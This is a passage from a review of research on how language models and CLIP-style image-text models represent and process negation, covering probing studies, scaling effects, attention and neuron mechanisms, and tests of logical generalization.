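A probe that gives the same output for "Greg is a nurse" and "Greg is not a nurse" doesn't detect the negation, but the model may still represent it. To test this, researchers usually compare the model's completions of a sentence with a missing word before and after adding "not". If the model handles negation, the word that made the original sentence true should no longer be the top completion, whatever the sentence is about.

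### Robins, birds and trees

Models handled "not" poorly in the first tests. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested two sizes of BERT, an early model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. For example, the paper compared how BERT ranked "bird" and "tree" as completions of "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". Both sizes ranked the word that made the sentence true higher in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones.

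Ettinger took these sentences from a 1983 experiment that measured an electrical response in people's brains about 400 milliseconds after they read a word. The response is sensitive to how well the word fits its context, and it didn't adjust to "not" either. People with time to think know that a robin is a bird, so their insensitivity to "not" occurs at an early stage of reading, whereas BERT has no later stage in which to correct its prediction.

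Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted negations into tens of thousands of factual fill-in-the-blank questions. The larger BERT model completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". In the largest group, about 20,000 facts, its top answer stayed the same for 45 percent of questions. For one version of ELMo, an older model, the figure was 89 percent. For dates of birth, negation almost always changed BERT's top answer, but the completions were often nonsense.

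Kassner and Schütze also trained a small BERT from scratch on an invented world of 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. If a subject was good, "is good" and "is not bad" were both true of it. The model reproduced about 90 percent of the sentences in its training text, both affirmative and negative, but got only about 20 percent of new sentences right. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. So the architecture could learn the pattern, although the model had not learned it by predicting text. But because the adjectives came in opposite pairs, a model could label the sentences correctly by treating "not bad" as another way of writing "good".

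BERT did much better on a few sentences that people might actually say. The larger version chose the true word in all the natural negated sentences Ettinger tried, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", but in none of the unnatural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences were more common in BERT's training text. In support of this, BERT's top five completions of "quitting isn't very" included both "easy" and "difficult".

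In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) put a sentence of context before each test sentence and reached a much more optimistic conclusion about such models. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) added control tests to a similar design. Several models that had seemed sensitive to negation, including the larger BERT, passed the basic test but failed the controls.

### Why bigger models first did worse

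Larger models did not at first handle negation better. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-Neo models on unfinished sentences such as "Baseball isn't a type of" and counted how often they gave a completion from a list of known wrong answers. The smallest model, with 125 million weights, made the fewest such errors. Putting the affirmative sentence first, as in "Baseball is a type of sport. Baseball isn't a type of", made every model considerably worse, because the models tended to repeat what they had just read.

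Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain the effect of size by splitting the task into knowing the answer and taking account of the "not". Their questions offer two choices, so the idea can be written as a formula. Let *q* be the share of ordinary questions that a model answers correctly, and *u* the share of negated questions on which it takes account of the negation. If the two are independent, its accuracy on negated questions is

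*uq* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*) = ½ + ½(2*u* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

When *u* is below one half, learning more facts lowers accuracy. With *u* = 0.2, raising *q* from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces accuracy from 44 to 26 percent, because the model gets better at finding the answer it should avoid. With *u* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.9, accuracy is 82 percent.

In the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, knowledge grew steadily with size, while the ability to distinguish negated questions from ordinary ones stayed low and then rose steeply. Depending on the model size at which this rise began, scores fell as models grew, fell and then recovered, or rose throughout. Better prompts and further training on instructions made the rise begin at smaller sizes. Truong and colleagues similarly found that only models trained to follow instructions beat chance on tasks that required reasoning with negation.

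Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that scored above 90 percent overall generally handled inferences with negation well, but versions of GPT-4o scored at or below chance on three kinds of inference when the prompt gave no examples. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy still changes greatly when the same negation is expressed with a prefix instead of "not".

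### A shift in the right direction, and often the wrong answer

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model ignores "not" or responds to it too weakly, so Zhou and colleagues also measured the direction in which negation moves the model's scores. They wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, for 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should lead to "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should lead to "dog". They tested six base models with roughly 7 billion weights each.

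Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points after the affirmative prompt and by 1 point after the negated one. The model gets the negated prompt wrong because "frog" is still ahead. But "not" has moved the scores 5 points in the right direction, so the pair counts as a success on the second measure, which Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy with late attention disabled |
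|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models respond to "not" almost every time, with sensitivity above 95 percent, but about half the time the response is too small to make them choose the correct word. Their accuracy of nearly 50 percent on a choice between two words is therefore not a result of guessing.

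The low accuracy could partly reflect the choice of words. Thousands of animals are not amphibians, and a model that gave higher scores to "cat" or "horse" might rank "dog" below "frog" for reasons unrelated to the negation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test using the average score of several right answers and several wrong ones. Accuracy on negated prompts rose only a little, to between 53 and 64 percent. Neither version measures how often a model would write a wrong answer, because the many right answers could together be more probable than "frog" even if each scores lower.

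To find what keeps "frog" ahead, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in all layers from a chosen one onwards, so that each token could attend only to itself and to the prompt's first token, which carries no useful information. This is a mild change because the last token already gives 64 to 80 percent of its attention to those two places. With the best starting layer, which was always in the second half of the model, accuracy rose by 8 to 21 percentage points (last column of the table).

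They conclude that some later attention heads follow a shortcut, promoting words that often occur with "amphibian" even when "not" comes before it. Published versions of OLMo 2 from different stages of training fit this account. The model's accuracy on negated prompts first dropped steeply, then rose and levelled off, as one would expect if it learned associations before it learned how "not" affects them. When the shortcut was disabled, about a third of the answers were still wrong, even with the starting layer chosen to give the best score.

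### "Not gas" becomes "solid"

A model could get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways. It could find words for animals and make those for amphibians less likely, which Zhou and colleagues call *suppression*. Or it could form a representation of "not an amphibian" as a whole and use it to promote suitable words, which they call *construction*. They looked for both mechanisms in Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

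1. In the early layers, attention moves information about "not" to the last token of the negated phrase. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activation at that token whether the phrase was negated.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries the combined result to the last token of the prompt. Disabling attention around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. Disabling it around layer 17 raised accuracy, so the useful step and the shortcut are only a few layers apart.
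3. Later feed-forward blocks promote particular answers that fit.

The evidence for construction comes from applying the logit lens to what attention adds in the second step. The top words included "solid" when the prompt contained "not" and a phrase about gases, "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Another language model judged the top ten words in each of nine layers and found at least one related to the negated phrase for more than 80 percent of prompts. This standard is generous, because one related word out of ninety is enough. The same method showed that attention pushed down words related to the phrase itself, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", in more than 30 percent of prompts. Both mechanisms therefore seem to operate, and construction is easier to detect.

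The third step has less support. Zhou and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and inspected the features that contributed most to the right answer. One promoted "metal" and "silver" after "not gases", and another promoted "Windows" for operating systems that are not open source. They found such features for only 8 of the 20 prompts they examined. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) studied a much smaller model and also traced the effect of negation mainly to attention in the middle layers. However, switching off the relevant attention heads had opposite effects on the paper's own sentences and on an outside test.

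### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon and colleagues tested newer models on a much wider range of questions. They took questions from six benchmarks, covering facts, logical puzzles and images, and negated each one in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". After discarding faulty questions, they had 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions. They asked each model the two questions in a pair separately and, if it answered the original correctly, checked whether its answer changed for the negated one.

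Adding "not" changed the models' answers in only 29 to 63 percent of cases, averaged over the benchmarks, with Llama 3.1-8B the lowest and Gemma 3-27B the highest. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers in 48 and 60 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, the models gave the same answer twice, which is like answering "Madrid" both when asked for the capital of Spain and when asked for what is not the capital. When the answers did change, they were almost always of the right kind, such as another city. Within the Gemma 3 family, the rate rose with size from 39 to 47 to 63 percent, the opposite of the early trend.

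Across the open models, a model was more likely to repeat its original answer to the negated question when it had been more confident of that answer. Models also tended to give one answer especially often to negated questions of a given type, and they repeated their original answer more often when it was that one. The second pattern may partly result from how it was measured, because repeating an answer often makes it more likely to be the model's most common answer to negated questions.

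### A shared signal and a favourite alternative

To explain these patterns, Yoon and colleagues examined cases where negation had worked, mainly in Gemma 3-12B. Information about "not" mostly reached the last token indirectly, going first to words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and from there to the last token in the middle layers.

Yoon and colleagues subtracted each question's last-token activation without "not" from its last-token activation with "not". The differences pointed in nearly the same direction even for questions with different answers, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to their average, which the researchers call the *negation signal*. Because the signal is nearly the same for questions about Spain and Italy, it can't specify which city to name instead. Subtracting it from the activation brought back the original answer in up to 49 percent of cases,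 so the model uses it.

The signal mattered less in other models. At the layers Yoon and colleagues chose for comparison, removing it raised the share of original answers from 14 to 40 percent in Gemma 3-4B, but only from 1 to 12 percent in Qwen3.5-9B, and made no difference in Llama 3.1-8B. Removing it at earlier layers had a somewhat larger effect in Llama. Still, one shared direction does not fully explain how these models handle negation.

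In Gemma 3-12B, three things change after the signal arrives:

- Heads that retrieve the original answer attend less to the word it depends on, here "Spain". In one head, attention to such words fell from 36 to 9 percent.
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which raises the scores of cities in general.
- Certain neurons in the feed-forward blocks favour particular cities, such as Paris, and tend to favour the same ones whatever the original answer was.

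Yoon and colleagues reset five attention heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without negation. This moved the balance between the original and the new answer 35 percent of the way back, compared with 2 percent for randomly chosen components. The neurons may do more to remove the original answer than to supply a new one. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to negation, the log-probability fell by 8.3 for the original answer and by 1.1 for the new one.

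A person can name a city that is not the capital of Spain by recalling that the capital is Madrid and then choosing another city. The model instead partly suppresses its recall of Madrid and gives a default answer. Both methods are usually right. Someone who answered "Paris" to the same question about 100 countries would be wrong only about France, without working out which city to exclude each time.

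A high score on negated questions can be misleading. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to answer such questions with randomly chosen alternatives of the right kind. On the type of question used in training, the share of changed answers rose from 58 to 97 percent, but the model now gave one stock answer to most questions of each type. Where the stock answer was also the original answer, the share of changed answers fell from 34 to 19 percent. A different method, which amplified the model's own response to "not" more strongly where the model was more confident, reached 97 percent and kept the answers varied.

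Yoon and colleagues argue that negation fails when suppression is too weak to overcome a confident answer. In failures, the head that had reduced its attention from 36 to 9 percent reduced it only from 38 to 17 percent. Strengthening the responses of the selected heads and neurons changed 42 percent of repeated answers. The link to confidence is less certain. If confident answers were harder to suppress because the model retrieved them more strongly, the retrieval heads should have contributed more to the original answer in the failures, but they did not in any of the four models.

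### Is it a fair question?

People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and someone who saw one on a form might well assume that the "not" was a mistake and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues had a language model check that each question was grammatical, unambiguous and properly negated, but told it to "judge grammaticality, not naturalness". Three of the researchers applied the same criteria to a sample of 240 questions. Yoon and colleagues report no figures for how people answer the questions, so we don't know how often a competent reader would change their answer.

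People also seem to process negation more easily when the situation makes it appropriate, according to *Pragmatic reasoning in context* by Portele, Boila and colleagues. For example, it is normal to say "The socks were not dry" when someone expected them to be dry. Some of the earlier tests had more serious flaws than unnatural sentences. One question in Zhang and colleagues' set reads "Child does not want?" and offers "love" and "marriage", with "marriage" as the correct choice.

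The link between confidence and repetition fits the charitable reading and weak suppression equally well. The more certain a reader is that Madrid is the capital, the more reason they have to think that a question about what isn't the capital contains a slip. The internal evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that registered the "not" and then discounted it might also show a weaker version of the normal response.

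But misreading can't easily explain Zhou and colleagues' results. One of their four phrasings, "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:", is an ordinary thing to write. They tested base models, which weren't trained to guess what a user meant to ask, and the models still ranked the wrong word first about half the time. Current evidence therefore supports a real weakness in how models process negation, but the share of unchanged answers in Yoon and colleagues' test probably exaggerates that weakness for assistants. A better version of that test would give the negation a purpose, for example by asking for a city to use as a wrong option in a quiz about capitals.

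The results also provide little evidence about models that can reason before they answer. Yoon and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were able to do so, and the internal mechanisms they describe operate before the first word of the answer. A model that first writes "The capital of Spain is Madrid, so any other city will do" has put the answer to exclude into its context. It can then attend to the word "Madrid" while choosing another city, much as a person would.

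Zhang and colleagues found that when prompts included worked examples with written reasoning, accuracy rose with model size in all four model families they tested, including families whose accuracy fell with size when the models were asked directly. But the examples also show that the "not" is intentional, so the improvement could come from the reasoning, the clearer task, or both. Telling models that the "not" is intentional, without letting them reason, would separate the two effects.

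### Alternatives and contradictories

"Solid" is only a contrary of "gas", and "Paris is the capital of Spain" is only a contrary of "Madrid is the capital of Spain". A general negation operator would have to produce the contradictory.

Both studies ask for a word or phrase that names an alternative, so even a system with a perfect negation operator would answer with a contrary, and the answers can't show that the operator is missing. The logit lens has a similar limitation, since it describes every activation as a ranking of single tokens and no token means "anything but a gas". A representation that promoted "solid" and "liquid" equally would be close to the contradictory, at least among states of matter, while one that promoted only "solid" would be a contrary that the model had substituted for the negation. A follow-up question could distinguish the two. If a model reads "The substance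 is not a gas" and is asked whether the substance is a solid, it should reply that the substance might be a liquid.

Suppression looks more like real exclusion, because lowering the score of "Madrid" need not favour any other city. But it only lowers the word's score as the next word. Words also get low scores because they are rare or ungrammatical, so a low score for "Madrid" does not represent a proposition as false. Neither study tests whether the model can use the result as a premise. In Zhou and colleagues' prompts, "not" applies to a description such as "an amphibian" or "in Asia" within a longer phrase, never to a complete statement.

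The best evidence for a general representation of negation comes from translation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) examined six open models in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. A direction extracted from negated and affirmative sentences in one language could add or remove negation in the others, and in each model a single feature from a sparse autoencoder was enough to control negation. To translate "Paris is not in Spain" correctly, a model has to keep the negation rather than substitute an alternative such as "Paris is in France", and these models evidently can. They therefore probably have a general mark of negative polarity, although they could copy that mark into another language without representing how it affects the sentence's truth.

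A mark of this kind would still not be an operator if it only added a fixed vector. If that vector is *n* and the activation for an affirmative statement is *h*, negating once gives *h* + *n* and negating twice gives *h* + 2*n*. Two negations should cancel, but *h* + 2*n* equals *h* only if *n* is zero. Some later step would have to cancel the two negations and combine the result with the content of the statement. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues used prompts with two negations, which would be the simplest way to find out whether the models have such a step.

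## Whether content and polarity are represented separately

To compare two statements, a model also needs a step that combines negation with content. To see that "John did not visit PlaceA" conflicts with "John visited PlaceA", it must recognise that one denies and the other affirms the same event. A model that registered only the content could not tell these statements apart, while one that registered only the "not" could not distinguish this pair from "John did not visit PlaceA" and "Mary visited PlaceB", which can both be true. The comparison therefore tests both subject-predicate structure and negation.

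### Same event, same polarity

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) proposed a series of steps for making this comparison and looked for them in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Each model reads one or three assumptions and then a claim, and should answer T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false, and U if the assumptions don't settle it.

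On their hypothesis, each statement has a content *z*, which consists of a subject, a verb and an object, and a polarity *p*, which is +1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negative. For an assumption *i* and the claim *c*:

*m*ᵢ = 1 if *z*ᵢ = *z*_c, and 0 otherwise
*ρ*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × *p*_c
*r* = the sum of *m*ᵢ × *ρ*ᵢ over all the assumptions

The match *m* indicates whether the two statements are about the same event, and the relative polarity *ρ* indicates whether their polarities agree. The answer is T if *r* = +1, F if *r* = −1, and U if *r* = 0.

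| Assumption | Claim | *m* | *ρ* | *r* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | (+1)(+1) = +1 | +1 | T |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | (−1)(−1) = +1 | +1 | T |
| John visited PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | (+1)(−1) = −1 | −1 | F |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | (−1)(+1) = −1 | −1 | F |
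| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceB | 0 | (−1)(+1) = −1 | 0 | U |

In the last row the polarities disagree, but the disagreement doesn't count because the events are different.

With several assumptions, the model also has to attach each "not" to the right event, which a bag of words can't do.

Doan and colleagues allow at most one assumption to match the claim. If the assumptions included both "John visited PlaceA" and "John did not visit PlaceA", the two terms would cancel and *r* would be 0, so the contradiction would get the same answer as a lack of information.

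### Seven models on the same task

They tested seven models of similar size on the task and took whichever of T, F and U had the highest logit as the answer, so the models could not reason in writing before answering.

| Model | One assumption, same event | One assumption, different event | Three assumptions, one relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
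| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Four of the seven models scored below 60 percent when the events were different. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered T almost every time, which is right for half of the matching pairs and none of the others. OLMo 3 and Granite 4.1 compared polarities well but often gave a definite answer about an event that the assumption didn't mention. Comparing polarities is evidently easier for these models than detecting when the comparison is relevant.

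In the models that passed, changing the polarity of the relevant assumption shifted the balance between T and F much more than changing the polarity of an irrelevant one, 37 times as much for Qwen3-8B and 15 times as much for Phi-4 Mini. Their answers also bear on whether a model replaces a negation with a contrary, as when "not gas" leads to "solid". A model that turned "John did not visit PlaceA" into "John visited PlaceB" would call the second statement true, but Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini nearly always answered U when the events differed. This is a fairly easy test, since John could visit both places and PlaceB isn't the obvious alternative to PlaceA.

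Doan and colleagues examined the internals of only these two models, which they chose because both behaved as the hypothesis predicts. The internal results show how a model can do the task, but other models may do it differently or not at all.

### Moving one component at a time

They looked for the variables with *distributed alignment search*, a form of interchange intervention that moves only part of an activation from one run to another. A training procedure looks for directions in activation space, here 64 of them, such that moving the part of the activation that lies along them changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts:

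*h*_new = *h*_base + *P*(*h*_source − *h*_base)

The matrix *P* keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the 64 directions. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

Since the search looks for directions that produce the predicted answers, it might find some that do so for the wrong reason. Doan and colleagues therefore tested the directions on new events and added controls that distinguish each variable from alternative explanations. For example, one control moves only the claim's polarity from a pair of negative statements to a pair of affirmative ones, when the answer to both pairs is T. The affirmative pair's answer should change to F, but it would stay T if the component actually held the negative pair's answer.

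For each variable, the table gives the share of answers that matched the prediction on the worst-performing control at the best layer. A component with no effect would score about 0, because every set of controls includes cases where the answer must change.

| Variable moved | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, just before answer | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, just before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
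| Assumption's polarity | 70.2% | 15.3% | 68.3% | 41.7% |
| Claim's polarity | 88.1% | 13.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| Relative polarity | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Match | 90.7% | 62.9% | 88.4% | 68.9% |

The first two rows are better evidence on whether polarity is separate from content than the scores for relative polarity, although those scores are the most impressive. Doan and colleagues also tested moving the polarity from a source that was usually about a different event. The models' accuracy stayed at 88 to 98 percent when the source had the same polarity, and they gave the predicted new answer 77 to 95 percent of the time when it had the opposite polarity. These models therefore have a mark of polarity at the end of the claim that works for different events, much as the tags that bind a person to a city work for different people and cities.

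The models also use these components. At the end of the claim, overwriting one with its value from a random example lowered accuracy by 36 to 60 percentage points more than overwriting a random component of the same size. Just before the model answers, the individual polarities are much harder to move separately, while relative polarity remains easy to move. This pattern is consistent with the model having combined the two polarities and no longer using them individually.

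### Relative polarity or just the answer?

When the events match, the answer is T if the relative polarity is +1 and F if it is −1. The controls rule out that the component holds either single polarity, but they can't distinguish "the polarities agree" from "the answer is true", as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. The near-perfect scores might therefore show only that the model has a component for its decision between T and F, which would be much less surprising.

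Pairs with different events could separate relative polarity from the answer, because they have a relative polarity but their answer is U. Doan and colleagues moved the relative-polarity component from various sources into bases with matching events. The table shows how often the base's answer matched the hypothesis's prediction, using the component at the end of the claim.

| Source | Prediction | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 Mini |
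|---|---|---|---|
| Same event, same relative polarity | Answer stays | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| Same event, opposite relative polarity | Answer reverses | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Different events, same relative polarity | Answer stays | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| Different events, opposite relative polarity | Answer reverses | 99.9% | 99.6% |

A source with different events changed the answer nearly every time, whatever its relative polarity, so the high score in the last row isn't evidence that relative polarity carried over. The model may not compute relative polarity when the events don't match, since the answer is U either way, or it may represent it differently in that case. The search may also have found directions that reverse the answer whenever the source's events differ, because all the sources with different events in its training examples had the opposite relative polarity.

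This possibility also affects the main evidence that the model combines match with relative polarity. In that experiment, the base had different events, so its answer was U. The researchers took the match from one source and the relative polarity from another. The second source's answer was also U, so copying it could not produce the predicted F or T. In Qwen3-8B, moving both components gave the predicted answer in 92.3 percent of cases where it was F and 98.5 percent where it was T. In Phi-4 Mini, the corresponding figures were 62.8 and 92.3 percent. Moving only one component gave the predicted answer in at most 12.5 percent of cases.

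In the earlier test, moving only the match into a base with different events made the model answer according to the base's own polarities at least 88 percent of the time. If that move almost always failed here, the expected answer must usually have been the opposite of the one the base's polarities would give. A component that reverses the answer whenever it comes from a source with different events would pass such a test without carrying any relative polarity. Doan and colleagues conclude only that the two components interact, which is as much as the results support. They say they have not shown that the model literally multiplies one by the other.

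### "Never", "failed to" and "no one"

If the polarity component is the decision between T and F, it should work for any wording that the model understands. The search used only sentences with "did not", but the directions it found for relative polarity also worked for "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that", with scores of at least 96.8 percent. The individual polarities, which are again the better test, generalized less well. For "failed to", which contains no negative word, the score for the claim's polarity fell from 88 to 67 percent in Qwen3-8B and from 77 to 60 percent in Phi-4 Mini. The component therefore responds to more than the word "not", but it is less reliable where the negation is less explicit.

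For more natural text, Doan and colleagues used MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether the second sentence follows from the first. They found 155 pairs for which all four combinations of polarity were available with the expected answers. Qwen3-8B answered 80.2 percent of the 620 items correctly and got all four right for 54.8 percent of the pairs. The figures for Phi-4 Mini were 54.8 and 18.1 percent.

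Moving relative polarity just before the answer shifted the balance between T and F in the predicted direction in 84 to 95 percent of cases. At the end of the claim, the position that gave the best evidence in the artificial sentences, moving the opposite relative polarity reversed the balance in only 41 percent of Qwen3-8B's cases. Moving the match changed a definite answer to U in 78 to 89 percent of cases, but changed U to the right definite answer in only about 65 percent. Recognising that two naturally worded sentences describe the same event seems to be the harder part here too.

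Doan and colleagues point out that the hypothesis fails on ordinary sentences with quantifiers. "No one visited PlaceA" has a different subject from "John visited PlaceA", so *m* is 0 and the predicted answer is U. But the right answer is F, because if no one visited PlaceA, John didn't. A model that answers F must relate "no one" to "John" in some way the scheme doesn't describe. The scheme also doesn't describe how a model makes any other inference between statements whose contents are related but not identical, such as from "John danced" to "John moved".

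### Flowers, plants and an earlier intervention

Inferences of that kind were the subject of the first experiment to look for negation with interchange interventions, which Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) describe in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but not the reverse. Negation turns this around, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". A short algorithm gives the right answer in every case:

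1. Work out which of the two words is more general, and store the result in a variable called *lexrel*.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse *lexrel*.
3. Output the result.

Geiger and colleagues wrote 2,678 pairs of this kind, 1,202 of them with "not". They first tested a version of BERT trained on a standard inference dataset. It got 94.4 percent of the affirmative pairs right but only 2.2 percent of the negated ones. With two possible answers, a score so far below 50 percent means BERT was consistently applying the affirmative rule, as if "not" were absent. Only 38 examples in the training dataset had negation in both sentences, but adding a second dataset with about 18,000 such examples barely helped.

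After further training on some of the negated pairs, BERT reached 90 percent on negated pairs whose key words were not in that training set. This result shows little by itself, because a bag-of-words model reached 95.5 percent. But BERT kept almost all of its accuracy on the standard examples, while the bag-of-words model did much worse on them than before.

To test whether BERT stored and used *lexrel*, Geiger and colleagues copied whole activations between pairs. Probes could read *lexrel* at 34 of the 36 places they considered, so probing did not show where BERT used it. They picked the most promising place and ran about 7 million interventions there, one for each choice of base and source. BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts for every combination within certain groups of examples, the largest of which had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. Groups this large would almost never arise by chance.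 But even the largest contains less than 4 percent of the examples and only 13 of the 69 more specific words, so the word "partially" in the paper's title is accurate.

Small groups don't show that BERT lacked the algorithm elsewhere. The variable could have been in different places for different sentences, and copying a whole activation also copies everything else stored there. Distributed alignment search, which Doan and colleagues used, reduces this second problem by copying only part of the activation. They also found their variables in models that had no extra training on the task, which makes the result more relevant to how general-purpose models work.

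### Negation in a combination the network has never seen

A representation of polarity that works for the verbs "visit", "open" and "paint" may still be limited to simple sentences. Full negation should apply to any proposition, including complex ones. This is hard to test on a large language model because its training text contains "not" in nearly every kind of construction. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) instead trained small networks from scratch and controlled exactly which combinations appeared in the training data.

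Langedijk and colleagues trained a transformer with about 1.8 million weights to read a logical formula and output values for its variables that make the formula true. For "not *a*, and either *b* or *c*", a correct output is *a* = 0, *b* = 1. The transformer solved 94 percent of new formulas drawn from the same mixture as its training set. They then trained other networks on data that lacked one combination. To remove "not" applied to "or", for example, they rewrote every "not (A or B)" as "not A and not B", which is true in the same cases. The training data still contained "or" and still contained "not" applied to other things, and the required outputs were unchanged.

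| Combination missing from training | Accuracy on that combination |
|---|---|
| "not" applied to "or" | 18% |
| "not" applied to "and" | 35% |
| "not" applied to "exclusive or" | 25% |
| "not" applied to the variable *b* | 98% |
| "and" with a negated first part | 100% |
| "and" applied to "exclusive or" | 97% |
| "if and only if" with a negated part | 98% |

Random guessing would score 26 percent. The transformer could negate a variable it had never seen negated and use "and" in new combinations, but it couldn't apply "not" to an unfamiliar operator. In about half to two thirds of the test cases with such a combination, it gave the same output as when the researchers deleted the "not". For example, it set both variables to 1 for "not (*e* and *b*)", the only choice that makes the formula false.

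The unfamiliar sequence of symbols doesn't fully explain the failure, because "and" followed directly by "not" was also new and caused no trouble. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the transformer learns a separate negation for each operator instead of a single one. Other designs did better on some combinations. A transformer that received each symbol's place in the formula's structure scored 69 percent on "not" with "and" and 59 percent on "not" with "exclusive or". A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, scored about 70 percent on both. None of the designs scored above 25 percent on "not" with "or".

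These networks are thousands of times smaller than Qwen3-8B and were trained only on formulas, so their scores can't be applied to it. But they show that a transformer can reach 94 percent on a logical task, handle "not" correctly in everything it was trained on, and still lack a general negation operator. If a large model has learned several separate negations, ordinary tests would hardly reveal it, because its training text would have covered the combinations the tests use.

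### "A dog" and "no dog" in image-text models

In models that match images with captions, a caption's polarity often has little effect on the match. CLIP, the best-known of these models, turns the image and the caption into separate vectors and scores the match by their cosine similarity. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) found that such models often give "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same vector. In one of its multiple-choice tests, CLIP chose the right caption 82 percent of the time when it was affirmative and 3 percent when it was negative. Guessing among the four captions would score 25 percent. CLIP scored below that on negative captions because the wrong choices include false negations. For a picture of a dog, it tends to give a high score to "There is no dog" because the caption mentions a dog.

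Newer and larger models of this type still have the problem. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated encoders from several model families on another of these tests, and none scored above about 32 percent overall. The So400m version of SigLIP 2, one of the most recent, scored 23.9 percent. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that CLIP scored 69.1 percent on the same test when the right caption was affirmative, 39.3 percent when it affirmed one thing and denied another, and 6.8 percent when it only denied something.

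CLIP also mixes up which attribute belongs to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether it could choose between captions like "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". CLIP was right 50 to 56 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Yet linear probes could read the colour of a particular object from the image vector with 95 to 99 percent accuracy and from the caption vector with 99 to 100 percent, even for pairings that were not in the probes' training data. Both vectors therefore encode which colour belongs to which object, but CLIP's comparison of the two vectors fails to use that information.

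Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trained a classifier to detect polarity from the activations in CLIP's text encoder for 4,000 captions and their negations. By the fourth layer, it identified the negated captions with at least 99 percent accuracy. The classifier may be detecting little more than negative words, but shifting the activations for negated searches along its direction raised the share with a correct top result from 44.9 to 54.3 percent. A larger model that could inspect the images judged whether the results were correct.

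Kim and colleagues argue that a single similarity score makes it hard to do better. Take the query "a cat without a dog" and two images that differ only in that the second also contains a dog. In an idealised model, the first image's lead over the second is

−*α* × *β*

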